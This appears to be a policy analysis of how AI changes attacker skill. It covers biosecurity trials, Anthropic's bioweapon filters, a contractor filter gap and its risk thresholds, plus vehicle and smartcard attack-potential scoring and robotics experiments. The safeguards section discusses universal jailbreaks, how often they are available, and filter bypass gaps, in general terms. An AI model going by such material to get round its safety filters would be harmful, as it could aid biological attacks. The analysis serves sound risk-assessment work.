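The virologists gave the least accurate estimates, although they knew the work best. They overestimated beginners even without AI, perhaps because people forget how hard a familiar skill was to learn. With only 17 virologists, the size of the gap is uncertain. It is still a reason for caution when a threat model relies on a few specialists to judge difficulty, because they could make the model too pessimistic as easily as too optimistic.

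Parry and colleagues note that models' scores on written tests, by contrast, have risen faster than most forecasters expected. People underestimated this progress and overestimated how much it would help someone working in a laboratory. Both mistakes could come from treating "expert-level virology" as a single ability.

After learning the results, most forecasters lowered their predictions for later trials. They expected 7% of beginners with AI to succeed if Active Site repeated the trial with 2026 models, and 11% with models from 2030. The forecasters assumed slow progress, and they made these predictions before SecureBio and RAND showed how often the 2025 models had given wrong advice. If 20% or 25% succeeded in a repeat trial, the old finding would clearly be out of date.

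### From a score to a risk

Neither a test score nor a success rate measures how likely an attack is. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) introduces a paper on how far these measurements are from an estimate of real-world risk. Luca Righetti, a co-author of the laboratory trial, also wrote a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) on turning capability test results into risk assessments.

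Testing a model can't provide several of the numbers needed for the conversion. Suppose, again with invented figures, that somebody attempts a biological attack once every ten years on average, and 5% of attempts succeed. The yearly risk of a successful attack is then 0.5%. If AI doubles the success rate, the risk rises to 1%. If easier access also leads twice as many people to try, it rises to 2%. A laboratory trial could help estimate the change in the success rate but not the change in the number of attempts, and an error in either would matter equally.

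In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters to estimate the yearly risk, as of 2028, of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people (*Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*). The median expert put it at 0.3%, according to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, and raised this to 1.5% if models gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

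That fivefold increase depends on a link between answering questions and enabling attacks, which the laboratory trial called into question. In the later survey, Parry and colleagues asked about a similar outbreak in 2028, but also counted one that caused $1 trillion in damage. The median forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after respondents learned the trial's results. Of the 65 who answered both times, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it.

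The two surveys included different people, so their answers don't form a single trend. Still, an assessor could use the exam scores to justify multiplying the risk by five, or the trial to justify cutting it by a third. Both figures are expert opinion, and both depend on a measurement that new models can make outdated.

Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters how a different laboratory result would change the risk. If a future trial found that 25% of beginners succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median forecast for a large outbreak would rise to 0.7%. The forecasters expected five times the success rate to roughly double the risk, presumably because they thought other obstacles would remain. An organisation could decide in advance how it would respond to such a result, but it would have to allow for the delay in publication. If the next trial takes as long to publish as the last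 one did, the models it describes will be at least six months old when the result comes out.

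## Anthropic's biological weapons safeguards, 2025 to 2026

In May 2025, Anthropic was about to release Claude Opus 4 and had to judge whether the model could help people with little training make a biological weapon. Active Site's laboratory trial would not end for another three months. Part of Anthropic's evidence came from a quicker trial, in which people planned such a project on paper. Anthropic has since published two long reviews of the risk, so outsiders can follow how its view of the attacker changed.

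### The planning trial

Participants had up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. A control group had only the internet, and the others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte marked the plans against a detailed rubric. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published that February, gives the results:

| Participants had | Average score | Compared with internet only |
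|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% | |
| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 points | 1.70 times |
| Internet and Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 points | 2.53 times |
| *Threshold for stronger safeguards* | *About 70%* | *2.8 times* |

Opus 4 scored below the threshold, but Anthropic still applied its stronger safeguards, which it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). They include tighter security against model theft, and filters that check conversations in real time and block help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) calls this "a precautionary decision". Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 would help people with basic scientific training develop a weapon, but it "could no longer confidently rule out" that possibility.

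The margin of error supports that caution. Opus 4's score of 63%, give or take 13 points, could be from 50% to 76%, or about two to three times the control group's score. The threshold lies inside that range. The top of Sonnet 4's range is 53%, and Anthropic left that model with its basic safeguards. Deloitte staff with biosecurity experience also questioned the models for three days. They found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in parts of the process, while Sonnet 4's improvement was too small to increase the harm.

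The trial doesn't show that Opus 4 would make an attack 2.53 times as likely to succeed, because the rubric gave credit for separate steps and everyone who used Opus 4 still made critical errors. Nobody would have passed under a strict pass-or-fail standard like the one in Active Site's laboratory.

Anthropic's own laboratory evidence came from a 2024 pilot in which eight people attempted basic procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Claude gave no visible advantage, but everybody did surprisingly well, which the company took as a hint that tacit knowledge might be less of an obstacle than many experts thought. The pilot was too small and its tasks too simple to support much of a conclusion either way. The evidence on planning was stronger and had changed quickly. A similar planning experiment in 2023 had found no significant difference between plans written with AI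 models and plans written with only the internet.

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) described the risk as "uncertain and not yet empirically established". The company acted anyway because a missing filter could contribute to an epidemic, which is far worse than an unnecessary filter getting in the way of some legitimate biologists. Anthropic cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion. At that cost, even a 1% yearly chance of a comparable epidemic has an expected cost of $160 billion a year.

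### The "core assumption" of February 2026

By February 2026, Anthropic had not repeated the planning trial with Opus 4.6, then its most capable model. Every model at least as capable as Opus 4 gets the ASL-3 safeguards anyway, so Anthropic saves this expensive trial for weaker models that might not need those safeguards. This is a sensible way to choose safeguards, but it meant that the February report's most direct measure of what people could plan with Claude was nine months old.

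Anthropic thought its ASL-3 models "potentially" met its threshold for helping people with basic technical backgrounds. It was unsure because it didn't know how skilled attackers would be, because experts disagree about tacit knowledge, and because its tests use safer substitutes for the real tasks. It rated the risk with the safeguards in place as "very low but not negligible".

That rating depended partly on what Anthropic called its "core assumption". Making a biological weapon takes months, so a non-expert would probably need dozens of answers spread over weeks or months. A single good session with the model would help much less.

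The assumption determines which failures of the filters Anthropic worries about most. A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to answer requests it should refuse. Anthropic gives priority to jailbreaks that work for almost any question on the subject without making the model's answers worse, because a beginner would need one to get sustained help. It pays outside testers up to $45,000 for finding such a jailbreak and less for narrower ones. More than 100 testers take part in an average month.

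The assumption also affects how long a failure can safely last. Anthropic had predicted that highly effective public jailbreaks would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. At one day in ten, somebody who needed help every day for 60 days would get it on about six of them, but somebody who needed only one session could wait for a day when a jailbreak was available. Anthropic learned of no such public jailbreak between May 2025 and the February report, but it took longer than it had hoped to fix the ones that testers reported privately.

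Anthropic also wrote that if the assumption were wrong, the filters would still reduce the risk, because they are also meant to block brief help and because many jailbreaks make the model less capable. But the company would be less confident in them. It had in mind a person who gets a detailed plan in one session and then carries it out without further help, and it had no confident view on whether that could work.

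The planning trial partly tests that case. People who spent two days with Opus 4 couldn't produce a plan without critical failures, which supports the assumption for the models of May 2025. If most participants could write a sound plan in two days with a newer model, the assumption would be in doubt. The trial could therefore have served as a signpost, but only if Anthropic had repeated it with its best models.

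The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz raises a different objection to the assumption in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), his review of the August report. He agrees that sustained help is more dangerous than a single conversation, but he thinks an attacker might be stuck on just one or two steps that a single conversation could resolve. This is more likely to describe a trained biologist who lacks one piece of knowledge than a beginner, who would probably get stuck repeatedly.

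Anthropic said it would take into account significant changes in how long an attacker needs access to a model, how many potential attackers there are, and how complex the process is. These are the right things to watch, but the published report doesn't give a number for any of them, so a reader can't tell how large a change would make the company reconsider.

### Contractors without filters

Anthropic's second Risk Report came out on 14 August 2026 and covered the period up to 15 July. In it, the company disclosed that its filters had never run on the conversations of one large group of users, contractors who rate Claude's answers for Anthropic.

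The gap lasted eleven months, from May 2025, when Anthropic first released a model with the filters, until April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that about 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging that would have flagged worrying conversations for review.

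Outside vendors had vetted the contractors. Anthropic wrote that many vendors "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors". CB-1 is the lower of Anthropic's two chemical and biological thresholds and concerns people with basic technical backgrounds. The company acknowledged that an attacker could probably have got a job with one of the vendors.

In February, Anthropic listed the people it knowingly allowed to use its models without the filters: up to 10,000 at a life sciences company, a few hundred others, and US government users with security clearances. It left out the contractors because, it later said, it "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". Anthropic had thought carefully about how long an attacker would need to keep getting past the filters, but 50,000 people could use the models without them.

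To find out whether anyone had taken advantage, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message that people had sent during the eleven months. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk:

| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number | What staff read |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | Not stated |
| Red-teaming, in which testers deliberately ask for harmful material | 378 | 30 red-teaming transcripts, chosen at random |
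| Everybody else | 62 | All 62 |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations covered material with both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

The argument about short conversations again relies on the core assumption, because brief exchanges are reassuring only if a beginner needs sustained help. The contractors averaged about 2,660 exchanges each, so the length of one conversation doesn't show how much help a person received in total. The search is better evidence because it covered every message. It is weakest for the red-teaming, where a malicious request would look much like an assigned one. If the 30 transcripts came from the 378 flagged ones, finding nothing in them would not rule out a problem in up to about a tenth of that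 group.

A smaller failure also involved contractors. In April 2026, after an outside tip, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors had gained access to models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, this access included Mythos Preview without its biological filters. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. Mowshowitz writes that the company checked the logs and judged the risk low.

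Anthropic corrected its February rating from "very low" to "low". According to an article on Webull, an investment platform, Anthropic also rated the current risk from known weapons as low and now acts as though its models had crossed the lower threshold. (Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) emphasised a separate change, also from "very low" to "low", in the rating for misaligned models.) Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic doesn't seem to define these terms strictly, so readers can tell that the estimate rose but not by how much.

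In May 2025 Anthropic had two reasons to think a beginner wouldn't succeed with Claude's help: the model might not be good enough, and the filters would probably stop it from answering. By August 2026 it no longer relied on the first reason, which made any gap in the filters more serious. The company wrote that discovering failures in the filters had raised its estimate of the chance of "other, similar issues unknown to us". It said it had disclosed the failures partly to encourage other developers to look for the same gaps.

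### Trained scientists in the September cases

The planning trial, the core assumption and the lower threshold all concern people without specialist training. But the users in the biological cases in Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report were scientific researchers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons*. WDBO (2026), an American radio station, reports that one user asked Claude to help make a virus more harmful.

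News organisations disagreed about how far the users had got. The Washington Examiner wrote that they had used the models "to develop biological weapons", while WDBO described attempts at research that could have led to such weapons. The New York Times used the most cautious wording, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. It also quoted Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who had reviewed the report before publication and called the findings "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. None of this is evidence that anybody completed a weapon with Claude's help.

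The cases show that a threat model built around beginners misses some of the people most likely to try. They don't show that beginners pose little danger, since Anthropic chose the most notable cases it had found, and a scientist's detailed requests may be easier to recognise as serious than a beginner's vague ones.

Anthropic's two thresholds don't cover a trained scientist who wants to make a known weapon, because the lower one concerns people with less skill and the higher one covers only novel weapons. As Mowshowitz summarises it, Anthropic reasons that well-resourced groups could already make known weapons, so AI wouldn't change much for them. He replies that making the work much easier still matters.

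The filters cover part of that space, since they block dangerous content whoever asks for it. But in February, Haiku 4.5 and several older models lacked them and had only the basic safeguards, because Anthropic believed these models could give attackers little help even if fully accessible. Its evidence included Sonnet 4's result in the planning trial, which measured help to non-experts. The trial didn't measure help to trained scientists, who might get more or less from the same model. The biological cases in the September report, like the cyber ones, involved only Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models.

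Attackers with scientific training are also harder to distinguish from legitimate users, because a doctorate and a post at a research institute make someone look like they should have access. In November 2025 Anthropic began exempting individual employees of large organisations from the filters if they could show a need, instead of exempting the whole organisation. It also began considering whether an organisation's own activities could substantially increase the risk of harm. Both changes would help against a skilled insider, whom a test of beginners' abilities would never identify.

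Meanwhile, Anthropic was trying to block fewer ordinary biologists. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how the company consulted experts and retrained the filter for Claude Fable 5, its most capable widely available model line. The new filter blocks far fewer harmless requests, and Anthropic verified that it still generally catches harmful requests and research that could be used for harm. The more a malicious request resembles normal research, the more the outcome depends on where the company draws the line between allowed and blocked requests.

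### The threshold for novel weapons

Anthropic's higher threshold, CB-2, concerns the help a model gives to skilled people. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 had not reached it. In one test, experts with doctorates used a model to write step-by-step instructions for reconstructing a difficult virus. Their instructions averaged 5.6 critical failures, and Anthropic had decided that an average of 1.8 or more would rule the threshold out. Specialists who questioned the model found that it helped them work faster and more broadly, but it didn't reliably produce new ideas or separate good ideas from implausible ones.

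Three months later, Anthropic changed the threshold from models that could "significantly help" the relevant attackers to models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, The Next Web reports. Anthropic then judged that Claude Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but said that whether the model reached CB-2 was "a much less clear judgment" (Anthropic). In August, it again said that its models might significantly help such attackers without meeting the new threshold.

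A model could therefore meet the old wording but not the new one, although Anthropic's stated aim was to describe the threat more accurately. Mowshowitz accepts that replacing rare specialists is a reasonable main worry, but objects to ignoring every other way a model could help. He also thinks companies should need much stronger reasons to relax a threshold when a model is close to it. The new wording assumes that a weapons team lacks specialists. If a team already has them and needs to work faster, a model could make it much more dangerous without replacing anybody.

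In the August report, Anthropic also estimated how likely a catastrophe from a novel weapon was. Mowshowitz gives its ranges for each step, and reports that the overall estimates ran from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade. Multiplying the steps together gives those same totals if there are about ten potential attackers:

| Step | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A given actor makes a serious attempt | 1% | 10% |
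| The attempt succeeds | 1% | 10% |
| Somebody uses or accidentally releases the weapon within a decade | 5% | 20% |
| All three, for one actor | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 500 |
| All three, for ten actors | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 50 |

Mowshowitz considers several of these figures too low and asks how many actors Anthropic has in mind. The number of actors matters as much as any percentage in the table. If AI allowed 100 groups to try instead of 10, the high estimate would rise from 1 in 50 to nearly 1 in 5, even if each group was no more likely to succeed.

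Anthropic judged that its next model, Mythos 5.1, also fell short of CB-2, "with some uncertainty". An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agreed with the conclusion but criticised the evidence. The judgement depended heavily on the opinions of experts, possibly fewer than ten, of whom only three covered chemical weapons. The reviewers could find no new automated test for this threshold since 28 May 2026. They also estimated that human participants in one existing test had received two to ten times the resources given to the model, which could have made the model look weaker than it was.

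The reviewers were most concerned that Anthropic had given outside evaluators a near-final version of the model to assess other risks but had disclosed no such check for chemical and biological weapons. Since April 2026 the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an outside review of the Risk Reports, but it didn't request one for the August report.

These tests measure models that the company has already built, so they might give no warning of a sudden jump. In his review of the August report, Mowshowitz describes the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview as several releases' worth of progress at once. With a similar step, one model could be clearly below the higher threshold and the next above it.

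## Vehicles and robots: attacker skill as points in a table

AI developers usually describe an attacker's skill in a phrase, such as Anthropic's "basic technical backgrounds". Car makers and smartcard laboratories use numbers. They assign points to each thing an attack requires, including expertise, and add them up. A higher total means a less feasible attack. Because expertise is scored separately, a later reviewer can see what the assessor assumed, change that score and recalculate the rating.

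### Five factors

The method comes from Common Criteria, an international system for testing and certifying security products. The evaluators' manual, Common Criteria's *CEM:2022* (2022), uses the term "attack potential" for what an attack demands of the attacker. ISO/SAE 21434, the international standard for car cybersecurity, adapted the method in 2021. Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, reproduce its example values:

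| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time to develop and carry out the attack | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
| Opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, multiple bespoke 9 |

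A total of 0 to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low.

In the Common Criteria manual, a layman has no particular expertise and a proficient person knows how that type of product behaves. An expert also understands the underlying algorithms and hardware and knows the techniques for creating new attacks. "Restricted" knowledge is the kind a company shares with partners under a non-disclosure agreement.

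Common Criteria uses the same cut-offs from 14 points upwards, but its labels describe the attacker. An attack that totals 21 points requires an attacker with "high" potential, whereas the car standard rates the same attack's feasibility as "low".

The manual leaves motivation out of the points because the probability of an attack is hard to derive from motivation. The total therefore measures how difficult an attack is, not how many people would try it. The manual also warns that its values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for particular technologies.

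### A worked example

Suppose an attack on a car part takes an expert up to a month and requires restricted information, moderate opportunity and specialised equipment. A new tool then lets a proficient person do it in a week, and nothing else changes.

| Factor | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 4 | 1 |
| Expertise | 6 | 3 |
| Knowledge | 3 | 3 |
| Opportunity | 4 | 4 |
| Equipment | 4 | 4 |
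| **Total** | **21 (low)** | **15 (medium)** |

The example illustrates the arithmetic and doesn't measure any real effect of AI. Either change alone would have been enough to move the rating to medium, since 18 is also medium. But an attack that began at 24 points would still be rated low after losing three. A company that records only the word "low" can't tell how close it is to the next rating, so it should keep the total and the five entries.

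The steps are also uneven. The car standard's table gives 17 points for time to an attack that takes five weeks and 4 to one that takes four weeks. The original Common Criteria table has smaller, monthly steps at this point and gives the five-week attack 7 points. A tool that saved one week could therefore lower a car rating by 13 points but a Common Criteria rating by only 3.

The manual covers tools that replace skill. It says that expertise or equipment can substitute for time, and that people sometimes create attack tools that need little expertise and give them away, as Butler did with Firesheep. Software that anyone can download counts as standard equipment, which adds no points. By the same logic, a widely available AI model would presumably add no points for equipment and would lower the points for time and expertise.

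Röttgermann, Blossey and Schülting, who assess companies against the car standard, expect different experts to choose different entries from the table, and say that no numerical system can remove that uncertainty (*A pragmatic Approach to apply HEAVENS Threat-Level for Attack Feasibility Determination*, 2025). They compared the points method with HEAVENS, another method they often see companies use, which leaves out time. When they estimated time from the other four factors, the two methods gave the same rating for 189 of 256 combinations and never differed by more than one level.

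That is close agreement, but leaving out time matters more if AI mainly makes attackers faster, because a tool that saved only time wouldn't change a HEAVENS rating. The hacking agents that the NCSC described in November 2026 mostly gave a typical attacker speed and persistence.

### After somebody publishes an attack

The first person to attack a type of component may spend months working out how. Once they publish the method, other people can copy it. Breier and Hou score one advanced hardware attack, on a component without specific protection, for different attackers:

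| Attacker | Time | Expertise | Opportunity | Equipment | Total | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventor of the attack, with unlimited access | 17 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 27 | Very low |
| Copier who owns the car or a spare part | 1 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 11 | High |
| Copier in a repair workshop | 1 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 15 | Medium |
| Copier who must reach somebody else's car unnoticed | 1 | 6 | 10 | 4 | 21 | Low |

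The component is the same in every row, yet the attack receives all four possible ratings. Publication alone lowers its score from 27 points to 11, even though someone copying the attack must still be an expert.

For two simpler attacks, Breier and Hou assume that publication lowers the required skill from expert to proficient and the required time from a month to a week. These are the same two changes as in the worked example, so an assessor who accepts their figures has a precedent for taking six points off a rating. But a publication has a date and concerns a particular component, whereas a better AI model may make many attacks slightly easier without anyone announcing the change.

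Breier and Hou recommend scoring an attack for someone copying it from the start, unless there is evidence that every new unit would require the original work again. Vehicles can stay in service for well over a decade, which gives copiers plenty of time. Under this rule, the assessor never relies on the skill advantage and so doesn't have to predict when it will disappear. Applied alone, the rule would make many attacks look easy, so Breier and Hou let companies claim resistance to an attack with suitable evidence. They demand the strongest evidence where an attack could spread beyond one car, defeat a central protection or repeat a published attack.

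Three events reopen a decision under their method: a change in the design or in the types of attacker the company considers, a new secret or security decision to protect, and the publication of an attack on a component family the product uses. Companies must watch for such publications for as long as they support the product. A general fall in the skill that attacks require would not clearly count as any of these events. The method distinguishes types of attacker by their access, for instance as an owner or a workshop, and not by their expertise. But if a company decides that it needs no special evidence, it must record the assumption that would reopen the question, and it could name expertise there.

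If several routes lead to the same harm, the standard's example is to use the rating of the most feasible one, so AI help with a harder route doesn't change the rating as long as an easier one is open. Breier and Hou examined ten published attacks on car components. Seven used a mechanism meant for debugging, programming, starting, diagnosing or updating the component, and only four included an attack on a cryptographic calculation.

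### Ratings that skill can't change

The car standard doesn't require the points method. It gives two other methods as examples, and neither can reflect a change in skill when an attack needs physical access.

One of them is based only on where the attacker is. An attack over a network has high feasibility, and one that requires touching the component has very low feasibility, whoever carries it out.

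The other uses part of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a common way to rate software flaws. It multiplies 8.22 by four numbers, for the attacker's location, the attack's complexity, the access rights needed and whether a user must do something. If the attacker needs physical access, the location number is 0.20. The other three multiply to at most 0.556, so the attack scores at most 0.91. Any score up to 1.05 means very low feasibility, so attacks that need physical access always get that rating.

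A physical attack could move from specialist laboratories to hobbyists' garages without changing the rating a company gets from either method. The skill assumption is built into the formula, so reviewing the assessment on schedule wouldn't help. Breier and Hou recommend a method based on attack potential for the hardware attacks that need evidence.

Unger, Arzoglou and colleagues (2023) argue in *Risk Assessment Graphs* that companies must analyse risk continuously because attackers' abilities develop, but that most keep their assessments in large tables, which are slow to update and prone to error. They propose diagrams that link each step of an attack to its consequences, so that someone who changes one step can see what else it affects.

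### Smartcard points that expire

Smartcard evaluators have revised the method furthest. The reason, according to Eurosmart (2022), the smartcard industry's association, is that a passport typically lasts ten years, during which fraudsters' expertise "will substantially rise". Eurosmart calls the result an erosion of security and advises managing it as a risk throughout the passport's life.

ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), guidance from the EU's cybersecurity agency, separates the effort needed to invent an attack from the effort needed to repeat it. Evaluators score both and add the two scores.

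| Requirement | Points for inventing the attack | Points for repeating it |
|---|---|---|
| Layman | 0 | 0 |
| Proficient | 2 | 2 |
| Expert | 5 | 4 |
| Multiple experts | 7 | 6 |
| Less than an hour | 0 | 0 |
| Less than a day | 1 | 3 |
| Less than a week | 2 | 4 |
| Less than a month | 3 | 6 |
| More than a month | 5 | 8 |

ENISA assumes that a different person repeats the attack with complete instructions from its inventor. It acknowledges that this is the worst case, since rival criminals may not share what they know.

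Under the guidance, when evaluators develop a new type of attack that works on other products, the certification body sets a date after which the time and expertise spent developing it no longer earn points. Suppose an attack scores 31, just enough for the top rating of "high" resistance. If five of those points are for more than a month of development and five for an expert's skill, the cut-off could reduce the total to 21 and lower the rating by two levels, even though the chip had not changed.

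Of all the cases, this comes closest to setting an expiry date for a specific skill assumption. It applies only to known attacks, and somebody has to decide the date. AI making laboratory work easier in general wouldn't trigger it.

ENISA defines skill by what a person can do. A proficient attacker can follow an existing procedure and make the kind of adjustments a user manual describes. An expert can invent an attack or adapt a complicated one to a new product. An AI model that reliably wrote a detailed procedure for each new product could reduce the requirement from expert to proficient, which would lower the score for inventing the attack by three points and the score for repeating it by two.

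Some skill would still be needed, because certain microscopes and ion-beam machines take extensive experience to operate even when the attack is simple and well described. Evaluators can require an expert for that reason alone, so the guidance allows for tacit knowledge, the same obstacle that biologists disagree about.

### Revisions since 2025

ENISA's guidance reached version 1.0 in October 2022, was updated twice in 2023 and reached version 2 in February 2025. The download page for ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2025) dates the final version now in force to 16 December 2025. ENISA promises updates "whenever needed", without a fixed interval.

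The experts who wrote the scoring tables expect to revise them as computers become more powerful and tools become cheaper, more available and more varied. Those reasons all concern equipment. Prices are easy to check, and the guidance classes equipment costing up to €10,000 as standard, up to €200,000 as specialised and anything more expensive as bespoke. The guidance has no comparable measure of how common expertise is.

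ENISA's listed changes for version 2 concern access to confidential information and a reference to another document, not AI. The guidance does cover machine learning as a way for attackers to analyse measurements from a chip, and evaluators must consider whether an attacker could obtain a suitable sample to train such a system on. This addresses AI as a tool for specialists, which is different from a chatbot that helps a layman do a specialist's work.

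Car standards are also changing slowly. ISO (2021) still lists the first edition of ISO/SAE 21434. Industry submitted comments in 2024, but other joint projects delayed the second edition, according to Eaton's *ISO/SAE 21434 2nd edition* (2025), a presentation that December. The plan was to keep the same scope and structure.

One of those projects has produced a draft, DIN's *ISO/SAE DPAS 8475* (July 2026). It introduces "targeted attack feasibility", the feasibility level a company aims for after adding protections. A target of "low or below" depends on the same assumptions about skill as the rating. The component in the worked example would meet that target before the new tool appeared but not afterwards.

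GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body that writes standards for secure chips, has described a working group of attack experts whose topics include how to score software attacks and how to examine large amounts of code in a limited time. Hacking tests suggest that AI is changing software attacks faster than laboratory attacks, so any points the group assigns for expertise could soon be out of date.

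The ratings can also affect whether a product complies with the law. iTeh's *prEN 50764:2026* (2026), a catalogue entry for a draft European smartcard standard, says the standard's security measures correspond to "moderate" and "high" attack potential and are meant to help makers comply with an EU cybersecurity regulation. If evaluators change the points, they also change which products can meet those levels.

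### Industrial machines

Factories, including those that use robots, often follow IEC 62443, a series of standards for industrial control systems. It has no sum of points. Each of its four security levels describes the attacker that the protections should stop:

| Level | Attack to withstand | Resources | Skills | Motivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Casual or accidental misuse | – | – | – |
| 2 | Deliberate, by simple means | Low | General | Low |
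| 3 | Deliberate, by sophisticated means | Moderate | Specific to industrial systems | Moderate |
| 4 | Deliberate, by sophisticated means | Extensive | Specific to industrial systems | High |

The owner divides a site into zones and chooses a target level for each. Choosing level 2 for a robot cell means assuming that nobody with specialist industrial skills will attack it. Unlike Common Criteria, the standard includes motivation, so the owner must also judge how much anybody wants to cause harm.

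Skills, resources and motivation rise together in this table, as expertise and resources do in NIST's capability scale. But AI could give level 3 skills to an attacker with level 2 resources and motivation. A Claude model has already completed AISI's undefended industrial cyber range, so an owner who chose level 2 because industrial skills are rare has a reason to review that choice.

### A robot dog and a beach ball

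None of these scores measures how much AI helps someone with a robot. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) provides the most direct evidence, from a small and harmless experiment in August 2025. Eight Anthropic employees without much robotics experience spent a day trying to make four-legged robots fetch beach balls. The organisers randomly assigned four to a team with Claude and four to a team with only the internet and their own knowledge.

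The teams first used the manufacturer's controller. They then had to connect their own computers to the robot, read its sensors and write a program to steer it. Finally, they tried to make it find and retrieve the ball by itself.

| | With Claude | Without Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 7 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Time on the four programming tasks that both teams finished | 181 minutes | 361 minutes |
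| Code written | 10,309 lines | 1,136 lines |

Claude helped most with connecting to the robot and its sensors. Online instructions varied in accuracy, and the team without Claude wrongly gave up on the easiest connection method, returning to it only after the organisers gave a hint. Once connected to the camera, that team wrote its steering program faster than the team with Claude, whose program was easier to use. Neither team got the robot to fetch the ball autonomously.

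Members of both teams guessed that the team without Claude would do better on a quiz about the robot's software. If they were right, Claude helped its users do more even though they learned less about the software than the other team.

The result is weak evidence for the size of the effect because there was only one team of each kind, so a single quick or stubborn person could account for much of the difference. The participants also used Claude every day at work, and Anthropic expects a smaller gap among people less familiar with AI, who would need time to learn to use it and would be less disoriented without it.

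### Claude without the team

Before the 2025 experiment, the organisers checked whether Claude Opus 4.1 could do the tasks alone, but it got stuck connecting to the robot. In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) repeated the programming tasks that June with Claude Opus 4.7. A researcher plugged in the laptop, entered the first instruction, approved commands and told the model when to move on.

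Over three trials, Opus 4.7 took an average of 9 minutes 35 seconds on the four tasks that had taken the human teams 181 and 361 minutes. It wrote about a tenth as much code as the team with Claude. Anthropic hadn't specifically tried to improve its models' robotics skills, so Ilie and colleagues attribute the gain to general progress.

The model still couldn't fetch the ball. It got the robot behind the ball but controlled the push poorly, whereas people using the handheld controller could see the ball drifting and correct it. A researcher with more robotics experience programmed the whole task. So experience still mattered for precise movement, although Ilie and colleagues think current models could very likely succeed with more time and supporting software.

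An assessor can conclude that it no longer takes a robotics specialist to connect to an unfamiliar, ready-made robot and write basic software for it. The experiments don't show the same for building a robot, designing its low-level control or using one against somebody who is trying to stop it. They also show little about drones, whose pilots may have to cope with wind, obstacles and lost signals.

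The car standard's points would not reflect most of the change between the two experiments. Times of six hours and of ten minutes are both under a day, so both earn zero points for time. The improvement would appear in the car table's score only if the assessor revised the entry for expertise. The smartcard table does distinguish the two times, by one point for inventing an attack and three for repeating it.
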